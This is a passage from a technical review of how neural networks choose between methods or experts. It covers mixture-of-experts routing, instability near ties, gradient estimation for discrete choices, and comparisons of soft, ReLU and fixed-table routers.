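| Router given hand-computed statistics | 0.165 | 87.5 | 83.1% |
| Ideal router | 0.150 | 100 | 100% |

The soft mixture computes weights for the four methods from the examples and averages their answers. The Gumbel router picks a single method, and uses softmax gradients during training to handle the discontinuity this creates. The 306-million-parameter model outperformed both, including when all four methods competed at once. In that setting, its route F1 was 76.8, compared with 63.5 for the soft mixture and 68.9 for the Gumbel router. Rewriting the numeric problems in natural language lowered the 306-million-parameter model's route F1 only from 84.1 to 81.6.

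Zhang and Ma also prove a bound on fixed mixtures. Suppose two kinds of problem are equally common, and each of two methods is unbiased on its own kind but off by Δ on the other. A mixture that always gives the first method weight λ is off by (1 − λ)Δ on the first kind and by λΔ on the second. Its average squared error from this bias is

½[(1 − λ)² + λ²]Δ²

This is smallest at λ = ½, where it equals Δ²/4. (The proof counts only bias. Averaging two methods can also cancel some of their random errors, which would lower the total.)

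The bound depends on λ being the same for every problem. Suppose λ = sigmoid(s), where s is computed from the examples and is about 3 for the first kind of problem and −3 for the second. The right method gets a weight of 0.95, and the squared error falls to 0.0025Δ², a hundredth of the bound. This gate has a gain of only 1, which is enough when the inputs stay well away from the threshold, as in the earlier examples. Zhang and Ma acknowledge that the theorem doesn't exclude such mixtures.

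So the comparison with the input-dependent mixture matters more, but the mixture's lower score may have little to do with its softness. In a separate comparison, a gate that used ordinary statistics of the examples had an error of 0.188, while the router that used statistics designed for this benchmark had an error of 0.165. Better information about the problem therefore made a larger difference than switching from the soft mixture to the Gumbel router.

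Route F1 can't distinguish a switch from a mixture either. If a model blends the answers of two methods, the measure labels it by the closer method, which is the one with more than half the weight. A weight of 51 per cent therefore gets the same label as a weight of 100 per cent.

Some reported figures are also hard to reconcile with the definitions. A baseline that always uses ridge regression should always be closest to ridge regression. Yet the best single method reportedly kept its label in only 74.1 per cent of cases when the format changed, and changed it as expected in 43.5 per cent when the kind of problem changed. This could happen if the baseline and the reference method had different settings. In another comparison, the ideal router has a larger error than ridge regression (0.180 versus 0.149) on the problems where it is supposed to use ridge regression.

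Zhang and Ma then tested whether editing the model's activations could change its method. They found the directions in a middle layer that predict the method, then copied the activations along those directions from one problem to another that calls for a different method. In the 306-million model, this changed the label to the intended method in 73.8 per cent of cases, compared with 18.7 per cent when they copied from a random problem. The directions therefore affect the answer, but they could encode either a discrete choice or a graded estimate, such as how many inputs matter.

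The edits raised the model's error by only 0.012, whereas using the wrong one of two methods raises the average error from about 0.16 to 0.29 in the paper's own figures. Many of the edits may have moved the answer just far enough to change which method was closest. But they succeeded even more often, in 85.9 per cent of cases, on problems where the original answer clearly matched one method, and there the answers kept 95.4 per cent of their quality. It is hard to see how the model could fully switch to the wrong method with so little loss of accuracy.

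Problems between the extremes give the most direct evidence on whether the transition is gradual or sharp. As Zhang and Ma made the coefficients sparser, the 167-million model moved gradually from ridge regression towards lasso. It also moved gradually towards Huber regression as they added outliers. This favours a smooth mixture, though an average over many problems can change gradually even if the model switches sharply on each one at a slightly different point. Changing a single problem in small steps would distinguish the two explanations.

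Zhang and Ma also trained mixture-of-experts models, which have a router built in. At the 306-million scale, the version that picks one expert per token did slightly better than the ordinary transformer, with an error of 0.161 and a route F1 of 85.2. But the experts didn't correspond neatly to the four methods, since only 76.9 per cent of the assignments matched the method that each expert handled most often.

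## Routers built into the architecture

In a mixture-of-experts model, learned routers send each token to a few of many feed-forward layers, called experts. This design adds parameters without adding much computation per token. Engineers build in the switching whether or not the task calls for it, so these models are a good place to study its benefits and drawbacks.

### Top-k selection

A typical layer handles a token with vector x in four steps:

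1. The router computes a score for each expert e, the inner product of x and a learned vector wₑ.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
3. It applies softmax to the kept scores, which gives weights gₑ that sum to one.
4. The layer runs only the kept experts and outputs Σ gₑ FFₑ(x).

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.9 and −1, and k = 2, the top two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The third gets a weight of zero, although its score is only 0.1 below the second's. Some models apply softmax to all the scores before choosing the top k, so the kept weights add up to less than one.

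*ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) illustrates the resulting jump with two experts and k = 1. The softmax weights shift from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) when the gap between the two scores changes by only 0.08. Assuming the first expert outputs +1 and the second −1, the table compares top-1 routing with a soft mixture and with the ReLU router that Wang and colleagues propose.

| Router | Weights before | Weights after | Output before | Output after |
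|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0.51, 0 | 0, 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.51 |
| Soft mixture | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| ReLU router | 0.01, 0 | 0, 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

A smaller change in the scores would shrink the other two differences towards zero, but the top-1 output would still jump by 1 at the tie.

The jump is smaller when k is larger. If two experts swap places at the cutoff, the output changes by the weight of the swapped expert times the difference between the two experts' outputs. That weight is the smallest of k weights that sum to one, so it is at most 1/k.

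Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, show that the layer is smooth wherever the same k experts stay selected, and that the inputs where the k-th and next-highest scores tie have zero volume in the input space. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) shows that the selection can't change if every score moves by less than half the gap between those two scores. If the gap is 0.1, for example, score errors below 0.05 don't change the selection. Even though exact ties have zero volume, small errors could still change the selection for many real tokens if their gaps are very small.

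### Near-ties in trained models

Small numerical differences can change which experts a router chooses for many tokens. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in one program, then recomputed the same text with the same weights in another. The two programs differ only in details such as the order in which they add numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Yet about 10 per cent of the routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

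Most of these flips did little harm. The model uses eight experts per token, and the lowest-ranked one has at most an eighth of the weight. The average divergence between the two programs' output probabilities was 0.0015 nats, compared with 0.0006 for a dense Qwen3 model. When Ma and colleagues forced the second program to reuse the first one's choices of experts, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so the flips caused nearly 90 per cent of the excess over the dense model. But a few tokens' probabilities at least doubled or halved, and such tokens were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

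*Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* (2026) stored a model's attention keys and values at low precision. Among the 2,553 tokens that changed experts, the size of the gap between router scores distinguished harmful flips from the rest no better than guessing.

The flips are a serious problem in reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates the text and another updates the weights, so the update can adjust an expert that had no part in producing the text. Reusing the recorded choices prevents this. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls this reuse the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for keeping such training stable. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that engineers can optimise the model like a dense one when the experts are fixed.

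*L2R* (2026) comes closest to directly measuring how decisive the scores are. A standard router kept the same top expert 97.4 per cent of the time when slight random noise was added to its inputs. The average overlap between the sets of eight experts chosen before and after the noise (shared experts divided by all experts in either set) was 0.968. Replacing one expert of eight gives an overlap of 7/9, so roughly 14 per cent of tokens must have had one expert replaced. The result depends on the size of the router's inputs and on the router's design, since one compressed router kept its top expert only 67 per cent of the time.

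The choice of the top expert looks fairly switch-like if the test is whether inputs avoid the threshold, but the cutoff between the eighth and ninth experts doesn't. With many experts, some scores will usually lie close together around the cutoff, and training puts little pressure on them to separate if swapping those experts hardly changes the output.

### Training a choice without a slope

The choice of experts is a step function, so it gives gradient descent no useful slope. The router learns only through the weights it assigns to the experts it selected.

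This signal can be misleading. In the two-expert example, suppose a higher output is better and the router has picked the second expert, which outputs −1. Raising the first expert's score lowers the second's weight, so the output rises by about 0.25 per unit of score. This slope is the same whether the first expert would output +1 or −5, because the layer never runs that expert, but switching to it would raise the output only in the first case. In a soft mixture, the slope would be +0.5 in the first case and −1 in the second. If softmax comes after the choice and k = 1, the router gets no signal from the loss, because the single weight is always 1.

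In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) find this weakness in four language models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. The routers chose well on tokens that the model predicted confidently. On the uncertain tokens that determine the outcome of hard reasoning problems, their choices were uninformative, and the same frozen model always had routes that used equal compute and gave a lower loss. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to a loss that scores only the route the token took.

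Engineers have several ways to get a better signal:

- **Noise.** Random noise added to the scores occasionally sends a token to a lower-ranked expert, so the loss can register how well that expert does.
- **Straight-through estimates.** Like the Gumbel router described earlier, the network makes a hard choice but calculates the gradient as if the choice had been soft. *Mixture of Thoughts* (2025) combines this with noise to route between whole language models.
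- **Running every expert during training.** DenseMixer, as *ProbMoE* (2026) describes it, uses the outputs of all the experts to estimate the gradient but still picks only k when the model is in use. This gives up the savings in training.
- **Better estimates from the selected experts.** *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training* (2023) notes that standard training simply ignores the gradient of the choice. Switch Transformer, a Google model with one expert per token, did worse than a dense model in all three of its pretraining comparisons, but consistently did better with the paper's approximate gradient.

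Routers also tend to favour a few experts. An expert that gets more tokens learns faster, which attracts still more tokens. The usual remedy is an extra loss, which for k = 1 is

E Σₑ fₑ Pₑ

where E is the number of experts, fₑ the share of tokens that expert e receives and Pₑ its average softmax weight. With two experts, an even split gives 1. If the first expert gets every token with an average weight of 0.9, the loss is 1.8. The shares fₑ have no useful slope either, so the gradient acts through Pₑ.

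Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, trained Switch Transformers on Reddit discussions with and without this balancing term. Perplexity was 23.65 with it and 24.80 without it, and a dense model with the same computation per token scored 24.90. Removing the term therefore eliminated over 90 per cent of the perplexity improvement from having experts.

*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model with clustered data, gradient descent trains the router to send each cluster to a suitable expert once the experts have begun to specialise.

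### Continuous routers at equal compute

If the jumps hurt training, a router without them should do better with the same compute. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) removed the discrete choice in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*. In their Soft MoE, each expert processes a few weighted averages of all the tokens, and each token receives a weighted average of all the results. A softmax sets the weights in both steps.

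In a set of 106 image models, Soft MoE beat dense and hard-routed models for any given amount of training computation. In longer runs of about 1,000 processor-days each, a Soft MoE model reached 82.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet from ten examples per class, compared with 82.7 for a dense model. The Soft MoE model had more than five times as many parameters but needed only a tenth of the computation per image. But the method doesn't suit models that generate text, because averaging over all tokens would let earlier positions use later ones. *Beyond Parameter Count* (2024) also questions whether experts that receive only blends of tokens can specialise as they do under hard routing.

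The ReLU router of Wang and colleagues works for text. It replaces softmax and top-k with ReLU(wₑ · x), so an expert's weight falls gradually to zero before the expert turns off. A penalty on the weights controls how many experts are active. At each step, the penalty grows by a factor of 1.2 if too many experts are on and shrinks by the same factor if too few are.

The table gives the validation loss of models with 182 million active parameters. Wang and colleagues matched the total training computation of the models in the first and last columns. The middle column shows a top-1 model that, like the ReLU model, starts with a short phase in which most experts are on.

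| Experts | Top-1 | Top-1 with warm-up | ReLU router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.936 | 1.928 | 1.921 |
| 32 | 1.874 | 1.869 | 1.852 |
| 128 | 1.852 | 1.841 | 1.815 |

The ReLU router's perplexity is about 0.7 per cent lower than the warmed-up model's with 8 experts and 2.6 per cent lower with 128. Continuity may not be the only reason, because the ReLU router can also vary the number of experts per token, and it uses more on rare tokens. It does not solve the problem of missing feedback, because a ReLU that is off passes back no gradient.

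Softer routing isn't always better. On seven language tests, the model with a ReLU router averaged 40.0 per cent and the one with top-1 routing averaged 39.7. Lory, which blends the experts' weights into a single expert, averaged 37.7, below the dense model's 38.2. These averages are noisy, since scores on one of the tests ranged from 46 to 60 per cent with no clear pattern.

Tran Huu and colleagues keep top-k routing but gradually blend in additional experts when a token is near a tie. They report that this makes the layer continuous, adds little computation and improves performance on language and vision tasks.

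### What routers learn

Routers make many of their lasting assignments early in training, before the experts have learned much. *OLMoE* (2024) describes an open model that selects 8 of 64 experts in each layer. Up to about 60 per cent of its selections matched those of the finished model after 1 per cent of pretraining, and up to about 80 per cent matched after 40 per cent of pretraining. Random routing would match 12.5 per cent. *FLAME-MoE* (2025) reports over 70 per cent agreement in most layers by the middle of training.

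Many of these assignments depend on the token itself. One OLMoE expert receives mostly Cyrillic, Devanagari and other non-alphabetic symbols, another receives days of the week and sporting events, and another receives family words such as "daughter" and "husband". In later layers, the choice of expert depends more on the word the model is about to predict. *OpenMoE* (2024) also found that many tokens go to the same few experts regardless of context.

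Specialisation by subject varies more between models. One expert in OLMoE's first layer receives nearly every token from scientific papers, but Mixtral, another open model, spreads tokens from every subject almost evenly across its experts. The OLMoE researchers suspect that Mixtral's experts began as copies of one dense layer. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that routing reflects the geometry of the model's internal vectors, not necessarily expertise in a subject.

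### Routing by a fixed table

If routers mostly sort tokens by identity, a fixed table might work as well as a learned router. Roller and colleagues assigned each vocabulary item to one of 64 experts before training and never changed the assignment. They compared several such tables on the Reddit data.

| Routing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Dense model, same computation per token | 24.90 |
| Learned (Switch Transformer) | 23.65 |
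| Current token, random table | 23.22 |
| Current token, balanced table | 23.16 |
| Current token, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |
| Deeper dense model, similar parameter count | 22.72 |

A random table that assigned tokens to experts outperformed the learned router, so the choice of expert doesn't have to be learned. It does have to be informative, since routing by position gave no benefit even though it is just as discrete as routing by token.

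Choosing the expert from a table also avoids near-ties. The choice depends only on which token is present, and tokens are discrete, so a small change in the internal vector can't alter it.

The table's advantage over learned routing has not held up well. Switch Transformer outperformed the table in one of Roller and colleagues' own comparisons with five routed layers, and also on Wikipedia text with a much larger vocabulary. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a table averaged 38.8 per cent, about one point below learned top-1 routing. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that, in models with about 80 million parameters, fixed tables raised perplexity by 1 to 2 points from about 34, while five learned router designs performed almost identically.

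*Self-Routing* (2026) found that a fixed random projection of the internal vector was competitive with a learned router, but picking experts at random was much worse. Experts apparently need a consistent subset of the inputs to specialise in, and many ways of dividing the inputs can work.

### Discreteness or saved computation

Running every expert on every token is the most direct test of whether choosing between experts helps. Wang and colleagues did the equivalent by training a dense model with feed-forward layers eight times as wide, which gave it as many parameters as the eight experts together. It averaged 41.70 per cent on the seven tests. The best ReLU-routed model, with each expert split into 64 smaller ones, averaged 41.69, and its top-k counterpart averaged 41.35. Routing nearly matched the wide dense model with much less computation, but didn't beat it. The deeper dense model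 in the table above gives similar evidence, since it had the lowest perplexity of all but needed more computation.

Baykal, Dikkala and colleagues (2022) show in *A Theoretical View on Sparsely Activated Networks* that switching can save computation even when the target function is smooth. Their construction divides the input space into small regions and stores one constant for each. For a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, 50 equal pieces keep the error within 0.01. Dividing each of three dimensions into 50 gives 125,000 regions, but the network needs to look up only one per input. Baykal and colleagues prove that for functions with a bounded Lipschitz constant, the computation per input grows exponentially faster with the number of dimensions in a dense network than in a sparse one. The router is completely discrete, and the network's output jumps slightly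 from one region to the next, even though the target function varies gradually.

Choosing experts at random can improve the output of a diffusion language model, which fills in several words at once and usually draws each independently. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, independent draws produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. *E-MoE* (2026) draws the experts at random before drawing the words, which can coordinate the words. When the researchers made the same trained model always take the highest-scoring expert, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.72 with one generation step and 2.14 with two. Both versions choose experts discretely, so the benefit comes from the randomness, which a continuous random input might also provide.
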